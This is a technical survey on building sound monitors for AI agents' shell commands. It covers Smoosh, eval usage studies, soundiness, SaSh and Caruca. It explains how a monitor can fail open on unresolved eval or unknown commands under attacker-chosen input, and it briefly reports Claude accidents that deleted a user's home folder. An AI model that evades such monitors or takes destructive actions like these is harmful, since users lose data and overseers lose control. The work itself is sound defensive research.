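A shell relies heavily on the operating system to start processes, open files and search folders. Greenberg and Blatt gathered these operations into an interface of 40 functions. The rest of Smoosh's semantics uses the functions without fixing how they work, so users can replace the operating system. In system mode, the functions make real system calls and Smoosh works as a real shell. In symbolic mode, they act on a simulated machine, which Greenberg and Blatt used to build the Shtepper, a web tool that displays each step of a shell program.

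Smoosh's symbolic mode processes commands without touching the real machine, but it follows only one path through a program. If a decision depends on an unknown value, Smoosh treats the value as empty or substitutes a default. Its simulated disk contains file names but no file contents, it can't run external programs, and it tries only one order in which concurrent processes might run. These simplifications make sense for a teaching tool, but a sound monitor has to account for every path. Lazarek and colleagues instead designed SaSh to represent a range of possible expansions at once.

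### Smoosh and seven other shells

A proof about Smoosh is useful only if Smoosh matches the language people use. To check this, Greenberg and Blatt ran Smoosh and seven other shells on three sets of tests. The first was the 418 tests in the official POSIX suite that don't depend on language and regional settings. The second came from Modernish, a library for safer shell programming that has to detect the quirks of whichever shell it runs on. Greenberg and Blatt wrote the third themselves. The table gives the number of failed tests.

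| Shell | POSIX suite (418 tests) | Modernish (312 tests) | Smoosh's own suite (161 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoosh | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bash | 4 | 20 | 30 |
| dash | 20 | 3 | 42 |
| zsh | could not run | 3 | 52 |
| mksh | 35 | 3 | 34 |
| ksh93 | 23 | 17 | 41 |
| yash | 22 | 1 | 43 |
| OSH | could not run | could not run | 39, plus 17 that hung or timed out |

Smoosh's perfect score on its own suite is weak evidence, since Greenberg and Blatt wrote both. They acknowledge that the suite is sometimes too strict, for example when it demands a particular error message. The official suite is better evidence, although they deliberately made Smoosh pass two of its tests that they consider outdated. Most of the other shells were the versions in Debian 9, an old release of Linux, so their scores don't describe current versions. Smoosh was about four times slower than the others on the official suite,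 though Greenberg and Blatt didn't notice a delay when typing commands.

Through this work, Blatt found that dash mishandled arithmetic on variables without a value. With x unset, `echo $((x=x+2))` should print 2, but dash stopped with an error. Greenberg and Blatt found further bugs in dash and yash, and typographical errors in the standard. They also reported ten bugs in the official test suite, all of which proved genuine.

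*ShellFuzzer* (Felici, Pozzi and Furia, 2024) automatically generated large numbers of shell scripts and checked whether shells accepted the valid ones and rejected the invalid ones. It also used tools that detect memory errors, and found eight previously unknown bugs in a recent version of mksh. The maintainers confirmed seven, including two memory errors that also affected bash. So even a mature shell can be wrong about whether a piece of text is a valid program.

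### The monitor's shell and the machine's shell

Shells can also run the same program differently without any of them having a bug, because the standard leaves some behaviour open. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 relevant uses of "unspecified" in the standard, for valid programs whose result it doesn't fix, and 17 of "undefined", for invalid ones. In one unspecified case, a loop calls a function that contains `break`, the command for leaving a loop. Most shells ignore the `break` because it isn't written inside the loop itself, but zsh and an old version of bash leave the loop.

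Greenberg, Kallas and Vasilakis point out that one machine often has several shells with subtle differences. For example, a pared-down shell may run the start-up scripts while people type commands into bash. A single shell can also have more than one mode. Bash switches to a stricter POSIX mode when it runs under the name `/bin/sh`. It failed four of the official tests in that mode and eight outside it.

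A monitor with its own parser and expansion rules models one shell, *A*, but the machine may run another, *B*. Let runs<sub>*A*</sub>(*c*, *e*) be the set of possible executions of command *c* in environment *e* under shell *A*. A proof that all of these obey the policy does not establish that those in runs<sub>*B*</sub>(*c*, *e*) do, unless something also connects the two shells, such as a proof that they treat *c* the same way. The monitor's stated assumptions should therefore include the shell, its version and its mode.

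A monitor can reduce the risk by using the parser of the shell that will run the command. Smoosh uses the parser from dash, the default `/bin/sh` on Debian and Ubuntu. It should therefore split text into words and commands the same way dash does, but it also inherits dash's parsing faults. Smoosh's one failure in the Modernish tests occurred because the parser mishandles non-ASCII characters. The parser also lacks some common extensions to POSIX, so it would be a poor model of bash. Two shells that share a parser may still expand words differently.

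Smoosh can also report when a program relies on unspecified or undefined behaviour. A monitor that fails closed could refuse such programs. This would deal with gaps in the standard, but it wouldn't catch bugs that make a shell depart from it.

### What a formal semantics gives a monitor

Proving that a static analysis is sound requires comparing its predictions with what the language does, and a mathematical proof can't use 98 pages of prose as its reference for the language. Greenberg and Blatt intend Smoosh to be that reference. The proof would show that, for every command, the analysis's predictions include every execution that Smoosh's rules allow.

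They didn't carry out such a proof, and some obstacles remain. The translation from Lem into Coq was incomplete, and they later thought it might have been wiser to write Smoosh in Coq from the start. Smoosh also implements a single behaviour where the standard permits several, so a proof against the current rules would cover that behaviour but not the behaviour of every conforming shell.

The semantics also shows where outside information enters. Apart from the shell's own state and its parser's output, everything that affects a command must pass through the 40 functions of the operating system interface. For each function, an analysis can either obtain the actual result or allow for every possible result. Greenberg and Blatt suggest, but didn't build, a read-only version of the interface that would read the real disk without changing it or starting programs. It could resolve a filename pattern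 as of the moment of the check, but not a command substitution that calls an external program.

The result of expansion depends on the state of the machine as well as the shell's rules. The rules determine what `$x` becomes if x holds `a b`, but not what x holds on a particular user's computer. A monitor has to get the value from the running shell, allow for every possible value, or check the command after the shell has expanded it.

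The rules also don't describe external programs. Narsipur, one of SaSh's developers, calls the shell's semantics "bi-modal", meaning that the interpreter handles the language's own constructs and expansion, while opaque commands run as separate processes. Smoosh describes the interpreter's part in detail, but for an external program it only passes the name, arguments and environment variables to the operating system and waits for a number that indicates success or failure.

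A more complete semantics of the shell wouldn't fill this gap. Lazarek and colleagues observe that different developers write these commands in arbitrary languages and often distribute them only in compiled form. Blatt's model used a special symbol for a command's unknown result, and Blatt expected even a finished model to need one because POSIX doesn't specify most commands.

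## Eval: how common it is and how static analyzers treat it

The shell expands the arguments of its built-in command `eval`, joins them into one string, and then parses and expands that string again before running it as a command. Passing a string to `bash -c` does much the same in a new shell. The Fedora Project's *Shell Programming and bash*, a guide to defensive programming, advises against both. It also warns that many shells expand some text twice without being explicitly told to.

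JavaScript, Python and R each have a function called `eval` too. In JavaScript, it takes a string, parses it as source code, executes it and returns the value of the last expression. Similarly, `Function` builds a function from strings, `setTimeout` can run a string after a delay, and a web page can insert a new script into itself. *The Eval that Men Do*, by Richards, Hammer and colleagues, counts eight such mechanisms in browsers. The idea comes from Lisp, a language of the 1950s. According to *What We Eval in the Shadows*, by Goel, Donat-Bouillud and colleagues (2021), Lisp's designer, John McCarthy, wrote `eval` to define the language and was surprised when someone turned it into a working function for users.

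Which variables evaluated code can access depends on the language. When a JavaScript program calls `eval` directly, the evaluated code can read and change the local variables of the function that made the call. If the program calls `eval` under another name, the evaluated code can access only global variables. Julia always limits evaluated code to global variables, partly to protect code that the compiler has already optimised. R lets the programmer choose any accessible set of variables, including those of functions further up the call chain.

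An unresolved string could be any program, so it also undermines an analyser's conclusions about the rest of the code. Static analysis depends on facts such as which function a name refers to, and the evaluated code may have changed them. Goel and colleagues give the example of `+` in R, which lets programs redefine even basic operators. After one unresolved `eval`, a sound analyser must assume that `+` might now open a network connection, so every later line that adds two numbers has unknown effects. JavaScript engines have a milder form of the problem. Evaluated code might create new local variables, so the engine has to compile any function that contains `eval` into slower, more flexible code, even if no new variables ever appear.

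A command monitor returns one verdict for the whole command, so a single unresolved `eval` anywhere in it usually prevents approval.

### How often programs use it

Some early research on JavaScript treated `eval` as a minor concern. Richards and colleagues found papers that ignored it, one that reported it in only 6% of 8,000 programs, and others that assumed programs used it mainly to read data. To get better figures, they modified WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, to record every call to `eval` and the string passed to it. Between 3 and 13 March 2011, they collected three sets of data. For the first, they used the 100 most popular websites by hand for one to five minutes each, logging into accounts where a typical user would. For the second, they loaded the 10,000 most popular sites automatically and recorded each for 30 seconds. For the third, they repeated this with a script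 that clicked on the page at random once a second. The three sets together contain 550,358 calls and 337 megabytes of evaluated text.

Goel and colleagues did something similar for R, a language for statistics. They downloaded 15,401 packages, almost all of R's main public archive, and extracted 240,327 small scripts from the packages' tests, examples and tutorials. When run in a modified interpreter, the scripts made 49,296,059 calls to `eval`.

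*Bash in the Wild* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied shell scripts by parsing them without running them. Its main collection has 1,352,768 Bash scripts from GitHub, and a smaller one has 14,387 scripts from the 1,000 shell projects there with the most stars.

| Code studied | Unit of counting | Share with eval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 most popular websites, used by hand | sites that called it during the visit | 82% |
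| 10,000 most popular websites, loaded automatically | sites that called it within 30 seconds | 50% |
| The same 10,000 sites, with random clicks | sites that called it during the recording | 52% |
| 15,401 R packages | packages with at least one call in their code | 22.6% |
| 1,352,768 Bash scripts | files that contain the command | 9.2% |
| 14,387 Bash scripts from popular projects | files that contain the command | 4.2% |

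These percentages can't be used to rank the languages, since a website is much larger than a Bash script and may load code from several companies. The 82% applies only to the 100 most popular sites, although Goel and colleagues quote it for all 10,000. The 50% may include some mechanisms related to `eval`. When Richards and colleagues later separate the mechanisms, `eval` itself appears on only 23% of the sites they loaded automatically and 31% of those where they clicked at random.

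The numbers of calls are even harder to interpret. One charting package, ggplot2, made about half of the 49 million calls in R. Sihler, Pietzschmann and colleagues (2024), who analysed more than 50 million lines of R without running them, note that static and run-time counts can differ because one place in the code can run many times. Counts from recorded runs also miss code that never ran. The R scripts reached only 52.9% of the places where the packages call `eval`, and nobody knows what fraction of each website the browser study exercised.

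Python matters more than R for most agents, but there is little evidence on it. Goel and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues (2018), who saw few uses of `eval` in 17 Python programs. The JavaScript figures are old and cover web pages rather than the server programs that agents often work on. Web pages frequently used `eval` to read JSON, a common text format for data. That use has probably declined since 2011, when browsers had only recently gained a safe function for it.

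None of these studies counted commands written by AI agents. The closest comparison may be a set of 7,931 R programs that Goel and colleagues took from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. People there often run a script and never return to it, which is also how agents use many of their scripts. The programs' 665,000 lines contained only 74 calls to `eval`, which suggests a monitor could refuse explicit uses of `eval` in such scripts and block few of them. But R's own base libraries call `eval` for basic tasks such as loading packages, so a monitor that refused every program whose libraries use `eval` would block almost all R programs.

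In the shell, `eval` is a fairly small part of the difficulty. Dong and colleagues found that command substitution was more common than `if`, which appeared in 70% of the scripts in the main collection. The command `source`, which runs another file's contents in the current shell, appeared in 18.1%, and its short form `.` in 11.8%. If the monitor can read the other file, it can analyse that file like any other script. Otherwise, `source` poses the same problem as an `eval` with an unknown string.

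### Uses that programmers could replace

Many programs use `eval` where they don't need it. One common pattern is to build the name of a variable or property as text. For example, `eval("foo." + x)` looks up the property of `foo` whose name is stored in `x`. JavaScript can do the same with `foo[x]`, which can't run arbitrary code from `x`. Richards and colleagues describe a German news site that created ten variables named after Flash plug-in versions, then looped over them with `eval` to find out which version the browser had. The program already had the version number and could have used one ordinary assignment instead.

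Richards and colleagues sorted the evaluated strings into ten categories with simple checks on the text. In the visits made by hand, 76% of the strings fell into categories such as property lookups, simple assignments and JSON data, which programmers could mostly replace with ordinary language features. The remaining categories were function calls, whole libraries and a varied group that fitted no pattern. The researchers had hoped to show that programs could do without `eval`, but concluded that their data didn't support this. Some sites used `eval` to load code from a server in the background, then the accepted way to avoid holding up the page.

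R programmers rely on `eval` more. Many packages use it to extend the language, for example to evaluate an expression the user typed as an argument against the columns of a table. R lacks the macros that other languages offer for this purpose. Of the 17,613 places where Goel and colleagues recorded calls to `eval`, 7,818 received only simple expressions such as variable names, constants and assignments. They say that R's more limited functions could replace `eval` in many of these, so the replaceable places in this group make up at most 44% of the total.

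Replaceable uses of eval help a monitor only if someone replaces them. An agent can often rewrite its own command after the monitor blocks it, but it can't easily rewrite a library that the command depends on.

### Ignoring eval or forbidding it

The simplest treatment is to analyse the program as though `eval` did nothing. This takes no extra computation and keeps the rest of the analysis precise, but it misses whatever the evaluated code does. That code often does very little. In the browser study, the median call performed four recorded operations, and only 7 to 8% of calls changed global variables. But about 2% of the evaluated strings loaded whole libraries, which this kind of analysis would leave out.

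Assuming that `eval` only reads data is not much better, because JSON and close variants of it made up only 22% to 37% of the strings, depending on the data set. In R, Goel and colleagues recorded 14 million side effects, such as variable assignments, in their 49 million calls. They also cite a standard collection of Java test programs that starts each program through reflection, a set of features for finding and calling code by name at run time. Static tools that didn't model reflection produced an incorrect map of which methods call which.

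A sound alternative is to reject programs that use `eval`. *JSAI* (Kashyap, Dewey and colleagues, 2014) presents a static analyser that covers a whole edition of the JavaScript standard except for `eval` and its relatives, which it disallows with a warning. The analyser has a formal mathematical specification, designed so that its soundness could be proved. It translates JavaScript programs into a smaller language called notJS, which has exact rules for how programs run, and its analysis over-approximates those rules. To check the translation and the rules, Kashyap, Dewey and colleagues ran over a million test programs, most of them randomly generated, and compared the results with those of SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Firefox.

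While writing the formal specification, Kashyap and colleagues found previously unknown soundness bugs in TAJS, another JavaScript analyser whose developers had also aimed for soundness but had not formalised it. A tool can therefore be unsound even on features its developers meant to handle soundly, so forbidding `eval` removes only one source of error.

How disruptive it would be to forbid `eval` depends on how many programs use it. None of JSAI's 28 real-world test programs did, so its evaluation doesn't show how disruptive the rule would be. By the 2011 figures, the rule would have excluded most of the largest websites. A command monitor remains sound if it refuses a command where JSAI would issue a warning.

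A monitor that refuses `eval` also has to detect every use of it. Searching the text for the word `eval` would miss some uses, because a program can give the function another name or create code in another way. When Richards and colleagues counted all the ways in which pages created code, calls to `eval` were a clear minority. On the sites they used by hand, the most frequent mechanism was `Function`. They found it worrying that research tended to overlook these alternatives. A more reliable detector would over-approximate which functions each call can reach, and refuse if they include `eval` or another function that creates code. In the shell, a monitor would similarly have to refuse when it can't determine the command name, since the name might be `eval`.

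### Working out the string in advance

When the evaluated string is written out in the command, as in `eval "mkdir docs"`, a monitor can analyse `mkdir docs` instead. In 2012, Jensen and colleagues added a more general version of this to TAJS, which replaces calls to `eval` with ordinary code during the analysis. According to *SEA* (Arceri, Dalla Preda and colleagues, 2017), the method works when the analysis can establish that the argument is a constant. It also limits how deeply evaluated code can itself call `eval`. Jensen and colleagues set the limit at one level because they rarely encountered more.

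The browser study tracked where each eval string came from, which gives a rough idea of how many an analyser could resolve. Of the 7,078 strings in the visits made by hand, around 600 appeared whole in the source code, and an analyser can resolve these directly. More than 3,000 consisted of constants that the program had joined together. To resolve these, an analyser has to work out which constants the program joins and in what order, which may depend on what the user does. The rest came from sources such as the contents of the page or a server's reply.

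Even a constant may be unavailable before the program runs. Google's site, for example, sent data as a constant string inside a new script that the page downloaded while running. Richards and colleagues count such strings as constants because they appear literally in a script, but an analyser given only the original page would miss them.

Another approach relies on regular patterns in past `eval` calls. *Eval begone!* (2012) presents Evalorizer, a tool that helps programmers remove `eval` from websites. According to Purdue University's *Dynamics of JavaScript*, the tool records how a running site uses `eval`, then suggests a patch with safer code. On logs from the top 100 websites, it had a success rate of over 97% under an open-world assumption, which allows for strings that are not in the logs.

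This works because most `eval` call sites use it the same way every time. In the browser study, only 399 call sites, or 1.4%, received strings from more than one category. Use is less regular in R, where Goel and colleagues found that 87.6% of call sites received expressions of a single general shape, compared with 98% in JavaScript.

Evalorizer starts from observed runs, and a programmer decides whether to accept its patch, so the 97% is not a rate of sound predictions. An agent's one-off command has no earlier runs to learn from, and patterns in past strings reveal little about a string that someone has written to be unusual. The method seems more useful for cleaning up a project's existing code, which would give a strict monitor fewer reasons to refuse that code.

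### Analysing a whole set of possible strings

An analyzer can also describe every string that might reach `eval` and analyze the programs those strings contain. If there are finitely many strings, it can analyze them one by one. The analysis is harder when a program builds the string in a loop, because there may be infinitely many possible strings.

Arceri and colleagues call their method string executability analysis. It represents a set of strings as a finite automaton, a diagram of states connected by arrows, each labelled with a character. A string belongs to the set if its characters trace a path from the start to an accepting state. An arrow that leads back to an earlier state lets a small diagram represent infinitely many strings. The analyser keeps such a diagram for each string variable and updates it when the program joins or cuts strings. At a call to `eval`, it looks for paths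 that spell valid code and builds a program whose behaviour includes everything that code could do. It then analyses this program in the same way and uses the result to continue analysing the original program.

This is sound only if every step over-approximates. Whether a set of possible strings contains any valid program is undecidable in general, so the method also approximates the parser. The constructed program loses some information, such as how often a loop repeats. Evaluated code can also keep calling `eval`, which could make the analyser call itself forever. Arceri and colleagues limit the depth of such calls and acknowledge that the analysis may be unsound for programs that exceed the limit. They also sketch a coarser approximation that would keep it sound. A monitor could instead refuse programs that exceed the limit.

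Mastroeni and Arceri (2021), in *Improving Dynamic Code Analysis by Code Abstraction*, use a small example that the earlier analysis could not handle. Slightly simplified, it is:

```
code = "x=5"
while (n < 3) {
    code = code + "5"
    n = n + 1
}
eval(code)
```

The analyser has no information about the initial value of `n`. If `n` starts at 3, the loop doesn't run and the program evaluates `x=5`. If it starts at 2, the loop adds one digit and the program evaluates `x=55`. A starting value of 1 gives `x=555`, and since `n` can be any negative number, the string can be arbitrarily long.

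The automaton for `code` has arrows for `x`, `=` and `5`, followed by an arrow that adds another `5` and returns to the same state. It is hard to turn into a program because each repetition adds only a digit. If the repeated part were a complete statement, such as `x=x+1;`, the analyser could put it in a loop. But no finite program in the ordinary language consists of exactly the assignments `x=5`, `x=55`, `x=555` and so on. In this situation the earlier analysis fell back on the set of all possible strings and lost all precision.

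Mastroeni and Arceri allow a single statement in the constructed program to stand for a set of statements. The analyser first replaces the repeating arrow with one arrow labelled "any number of 5s". It then describes the resulting set in terms that the rest of the analysis can use. Suppose the analysis records only whether each number is positive, negative or zero. The steps are:

```
possible strings        x=5   x=55   x=555   ...
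automaton               x=5, then any number of further 5s
abstract statement      x := one of 5, 55, 555, ...
in terms of signs       x := some positive number
```

The analyser can now continue past the `eval`. It has established that the evaluated code changes only `x`, and that `x` is positive afterwards. This description also includes `x := 7`, which the program can never execute, but it is narrow enough for many purposes. For example, this call to `eval` can't break a policy that forbids writing files outside a folder, because it only assigns a number to a variable.

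The last step has to suit the analysis. Mastroeni and Arceri prove that they can always coarsen the set of statements enough for the analysis to interpret it without losing further precision. For example, an analysis that tracks only signs does not need to distinguish `x := 5` from `x := 55`.

Both papers use small model languages that have numbers, truth values and strings but lack JavaScript's objects and the shell's expansion rules. Mastroeni and Arceri had implemented the conversion from automata to abstract programs but left analysing those programs to future work. There is therefore no evidence about how often the approach would resolve `eval` in agents' commands.

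No approximation helps much if the string comes from outside the program, because the automaton then has to accept any text and the analyser can't rule out any code. A monitor might do better if it could check the string once it exists, but this requires some control over the interpreter.

### Soundiness when someone may choose the input

Sound treatments of `eval` either reject many programs or work only in limited cases, so most practical tools don't attempt one. *In Defense of Soundiness* defends that choice. Its ten signatories knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that avoided deliberately unsound choices. They argue that modelling every language feature soundly usually makes the results too imprecise to use. The imprecision also slows the analysis, which has to compute and store far more possibilities.

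*In Defense of Soundiness* adds that many users can tolerate some unsoundness. Code completion is still useful if it misses a few suggestions, and a bug finder that overlooks the faults in evaluated code can still find others. The paper also lists security analyses among the tolerant uses. This makes sense for a security audit, in which a person uses the tool to look for weaknesses and may also use other methods.

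If a monitor's analyser treats an unresolved `eval` as doing nothing, it finds no violation there, and the monitor fails open by allowing a command whose effects the analyser could not determine.

Goel and colleagues object that assuming `eval` has no relevant side effects is "unduly optimistic". They accept that the JavaScript evidence, where most calls were fairly harmless, supported the soundy approach, but R's calls are more varied and reach further into the program. The problem is worse for a monitor, because whoever chooses the input may be hostile. Let *q* be the share of commands that contain an unresolved `eval`, and *h* the share of those that break the policy. A monitor that ignores `eval` misses violations in up to *q* × *h* of all commands. Usage studies can help estimate *q*, and perhaps *h*, for ordinary code, but once an agent follows an attacker's instructions, the attacker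 determines both. Goel and colleagues cite a study in which 53% of the malware samples used `eval` to disguise or carry out attacks. This suggests that the habits of ordinary programmers are a poor guide to those of attackers, though it doesn't show that a typical `eval` is dangerous.

Kashyap and colleagues similarly accept that unsound analysis is useful for some purposes, but they consider soundness a clear advantage when auditing security-critical code such as browser add-ons.

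The best reply is that a monitor is rarely the only protection. If a sandbox limits what a command can damage, an occasional missed violation may be acceptable. False refusals also add to approval fatigue, so a soundy monitor that rarely interrupts could make the whole system safer than a sound one whose requests people approve without looking.

That argument is plausible in general, but it seems a weak reason to ignore `eval`, because ignoring a feature prevents many refusals only if harmless commands often contain it. `eval` appears in under a tenth of the Bash scripts that Dong and colleagues collected, and in about one in 24 of those from popular projects. Agents' commands may differ, but if they resemble these scripts, refusing unresolved uses of `eval` would add few interruptions. The argument is stronger for command substitution, which is so common that refusing every unresolved use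 could make a monitor tiresome.

The manifesto's recommendations are more useful to a monitor's designer than its tolerance of unsoundness. It recommends that developers state which features their analysis handles unsoundly and compare its results with how programs actually run. The designer can use the list of features to decide what the monitor should refuse. The comparison can expose mistakes in the analysis, because any observed effect that the analysis did not predict is a soundness bug. Finding no such effects is weaker evidence, since an attacker can choose commands unlike any that the developers ran.

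## Predicting what a shell program will do before it runs

Even without `eval`, the effects of a shell command can depend on variables, files and earlier commands. SaSh, a tool by Lazarek and colleagues that warns about destructive mistakes in shell scripts, handles this with symbolic execution. It simulates the script with unknowns in place of concrete inputs and collects the conditions for each path the script could take. The designer of a command monitor might hope to use SaSh to allow any command that produces no warning.

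### The Steam updater bug

In 2015, the Linux updater for Steam, Valve's video game platform, deleted every file that some users had permission to delete. These are the lines responsible:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
# ... 342 more lines ...
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line tries to find the folder that contains the updater. `$0` holds the path the user started the script with, and `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it, so `/opt/steam/update.sh` becomes `/opt/steam`. The script enters that folder with `cd`, prints the folder's full path, and stores the output in STEAMROOT. The last line deletes the folder's contents to make room for the new version.

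If the user starts the script from inside its own folder, `$0` may be just `update.sh`. There is no slash to remove, so the script tries to `cd` into the file itself. That fails, so `&&` skips the `echo` and STEAMROOT ends up empty. The last line then becomes `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything under `/`, the top-level folder.

SaSh can find this without running the script. It treats `${0%/*}` as an unknown string, so `cd` might succeed or fail. Because `&&` makes the next step depend on the outcome, SaSh splits the analysis into two paths:

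| | If `cd` succeeds | If `cd` fails |
|---|---|---|
| STEAMROOT holds | the path of the folder that `cd` entered | nothing |
| `rm` deletes | that folder's contents | everything under `/` |
| SaSh's verdict | no warning | warning |

At the `rm` command, SaSh adds the condition that the deletion must not touch a critical file path, such as `/` or `/home`. It passes this condition and those collected along the execution path to a solver, which checks whether they can all hold at once. On the execution path where `cd` fails, the conditions can't all hold, so SaSh warns that the script deletes `/*` because STEAMROOT is empty.

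The full script has 450 lines, with 83 explicit branching points between the two statements. SaSh found the bug in 4.8 seconds. When the `rm` command is inside an `if` that checks that STEAMROOT isn't empty, SaSh no longer warns, because the failed path can't reach the deletion.

ShellCheck, the most widely used checker for shell scripts, is a linter, which searches the program's text for suspicious patterns. The 2015 version had no pattern for this bug. The current version has one, but gives the same warning for the broken script and the repaired one. Lazarek and colleagues (2025) compare two attempted repairs that differ by a single character. One runs `rm` only if the folder is not `/`, and the other only if it is. ShellCheck does not detect that the first is safe or that the second is certain to be disastrous.

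### Unknown strings, commands and files

Each simulated path has its own symbolic state, which includes the variables, the functions, whether the last command succeeded, the condition of the files, and everything that must be true for the script to take that path. At each step, SaSh turns a set of these states into a new set.

Lazarek and colleagues' SaSh reduces an unknown string to three facts: any known text at its start, any known text at its end, and a range for the number of fields that word expansion could produce from it. It discards almost everything else about the string, which keeps the analysis fast. In the command `rm $1/usr`, where `$1` is the script's first argument, SaSh records that the result ends in `/usr` and that there may be one field or many. If the user's argument ends in a space, the shell splits the text there and `rm` receives `/usr`, the folder that holds most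 of a Linux system's programs, as a separate argument. SaSh can warn about this split without listing the possible values of `$1`.

SaSh's specification for an external command such as `rm` has a condition that should hold before the command runs and two descriptions of the state afterwards, one for success and one for failure. Simplified, the specification for deleting a single file is:

```
before              the path is a file that the script has already read
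after success       the path no longer exists
after failure       nothing has changed
```

As a rough test for data loss, SaSh checks whether a script has read a file before destroying its contents. If a script moves one file to `x.txt` and then moves another to the same name, the second move destroys the first file's contents, which nothing has read, so SaSh warns about it.

The file system model is a flat table that lists each path as a file, a folder or deleted, and as read or unread. It doesn't record that one path lies inside another. In an example from the 2025 paper, a script deletes the folder `$1` and then tries to read `$1/config`, which must fail. To predict this failure, an analyser has to connect the two paths, which the table alone doesn't do. Lazarek and colleagues accept this limitation because the table is fast to search and still exposes many real bugs.

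The number of paths is a bigger obstacle. 83 two-way branches could produce about 10<sup>25</sup> paths. SaSh merges states that no longer differ in any way it tracks. It also starts with a quick search that follows only the side of each branch with more commands that can destroy something. In one Debian installation script, a dangerous deletion comes after a loop with 20 branches that reads the user's options. SaSh found the bug in 30 seconds with the quick search, but had not found it after an hour without it.

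### Tests on real scripts

Lazarek and colleagues collected 61 shell programs with 116 documented bugs, along with the corrected versions. SaSh found 97 bugs within a second and 115 within a minute. For a second test, the researchers rewrote the programs containing the 42 bugs that ShellCheck had found, without changing the programs' behavior.

| | SaSh | ShellCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Documented bugs found, out of 116 | 115 | 42 |
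| Bugs still reported after the fix | 0 | 7 |
| Bugs found in rewritten programs, out of 42 | 42 | 0 |

The researchers gave ShellCheck credit for any warning related to a bug, even an imprecise one, which favors ShellCheck in the comparison. The bug SaSh missed was in a Debian script that deletes a folder the user has named. Whether the deletion is a mistake depends on what the developer intended.

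Six of the programs come from accidents with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, including two in which it wiped a user's home folder. They are one to four lines long, much like the commands a monitor would see. SaSh found all eight bugs in them and took at most 0.12 seconds per program. Six programs are too few to estimate how often SaSh would catch an agent's mistakes, but on these it was fast enough to check commands as an agent sends them.

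The results on the 116 bugs probably overstate how well SaSh works somewhat, because its designers reviewed these same programs to decide which eight classes of misbehaviour it should look for. Better evidence that it works elsewhere comes from 44 open-source projects, including PyTorch and Kubernetes, where it found 70 previously unknown bugs. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 27 of them when the paper was written.

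The zero in the table's second row means only that each original warning disappeared once someone had fixed the bug. It doesn't measure how often SaSh warns about harmless scripts, which a monitor's designer would need to know to estimate false refusals. The researchers did run SaSh on 119 correct programs from a standard benchmark collection, but only to time it. SaSh fully analysed 77 of them within a second, 110 within a minute and 116 within 15 minutes. It hadn't finished the other three after an hour.

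### Why no warning is not an approval

In 2025, before they presented SaSh, Lazarek and colleagues argued that checking shell programs in advance could provide "guarantees about all possible executions, not just a subset". They imagined a tool that would sit between a downloaded installer and the shell and verify that the installer doesn't read or change certain folders. Such a tool would effectively be a command monitor. They expected it to verify what it could in advance and leave the rest to monitoring at run time.

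SaSh makes no such guarantee. Its published assumptions leave several ways for a harmful script to pass without a warning:

| What SaSh does | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Handles `eval`, and `.` for running another file, only if the argument is fully known | code that the script builds or selects while it runs |
| Gives an empty specification to any command it doesn't recognise | everything that command does |
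| Assumes that a command succeeds unless the script tests for failure | damage that follows an unexpected failure |
| Simulates three rounds of a loop by default, unless it knows the full list of items | damage in later rounds |
| Treats background commands as if they ran one after another | damage that depends on two commands running at once |
| Ignores `trap`, which sets up code to run when the script receives a signal | everything that code does |
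| Replaces the result of arithmetic with an unknown number | changes to variables made during the arithmetic |
| Stops when its time budget runs out | paths it has not reached |

The assumption that commands succeed matters even in very short programs:

```
cp report.txt /backup
rm report.txt
```

If the backup disk is full, `cp` fails and `rm` then deletes the only complete copy of the report. The script doesn't test whether `cp` succeeded, so SaSh analyzes only the case where `cp` succeeds.

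SaSh also puts a different question to the solver than a sound monitor would. Let *C* be the conditions collected along a path and *A* the requirement that nothing bad happens at some command. For most kinds of bug, the two rules are:

SaSh warns if *C* can hold but *C* and *A* cannot hold together, whereas a sound monitor must refuse if *C* can hold while *A* is false.

Consider `rm -rf "$1"` with nothing known about `$1`. Some values name a critical folder and others don't. *A* can therefore hold, and SaSh gives no warning. But *A* can also fail, so a sound monitor must refuse. SaSh is looking for paths on which the damage is certain, while a monitor has to rule out paths on which it is possible. (SaSh's check for dangerous splitting is an exception, since it warns if an argument merely might split.)

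Lazarek and colleagues chose this optimism so that SaSh wouldn't flag nearly every program. A pessimistic analysis would flag even the repaired Steam updater, because someone could put the script in `/home` and start it there. STEAMROOT would then hold `/home`, so it wouldn't be empty, and the script would delete every user's files. Pessimism also multiplies the paths to analyze. If `rm a b c` can fail separately for each file, that single command has eight possible outcomes.

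SaSh ignores commands that break the policy only in an unusual environment, so it could catch every bug in a large test and still be unsound as a monitor. A monitor can still use its warnings as grounds for refusing a command.

A designer could close many of the gaps by making the monitor refuse whatever SaSh skips, including any unresolved `eval`, unknown command or `trap`, and whatever remains unchecked when the analysis reaches its loop or time limit. SaSh's assumption that commands succeed is harder to remove because it applies to nearly every command. But a monitor has an advantage over a tool for developers, who need to know how a script will behave on every user's computer. A monitor checks one command on one computer, where it may have the current folder and the exact path of the script. It could then approve the repaired Steam updater in `/opt/steam` and refuse it in `/home`.

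### Where command specifications come from

Lazarek and colleagues wrote SaSh's small library of specifications by hand, but there are far too many commands, options and versions for a few researchers to cover this way. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that produces specifications from a command's documentation and from test runs.

Caruca first has a language model read a command's manual and list the command's options and the type of each argument, such as a path or a whole number. It then generates many valid calls to the command and pairs each with different arrangements of files. For example, a path can point to a file, an empty folder, a non-empty folder or nothing. For `rm` alone, there are about 8.7 million combinations. Caruca runs each combination in a sandbox, records the changes to files and the relevant system calls, and summarises the results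 as a specification. Only the first step uses the language model, so a mistake about a command's effects must come from the tests or from how Caruca summarises them.

Lamprou and colleagues compared Caruca's results with hand-written specifications for 60 commands and judged the results correct for 59. The exception was `git`, which expects a folder with a project's version history, something Caruca's model of files doesn't include. They also found errors in the hand-written specifications. One set treated `grep` as always processing each line independently, but it doesn't when counting matching lines.

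Caruca generalises each specification from a finite number of tests. The specification is not an over-approximation, because the command may behave differently in an untested case. Caruca doesn't vary environment variables, and by default it tries at most four options at a time. This limit probably matters little for ordinary use, since 99.6% of the command calls that the researchers collected from GitHub used at most two options.

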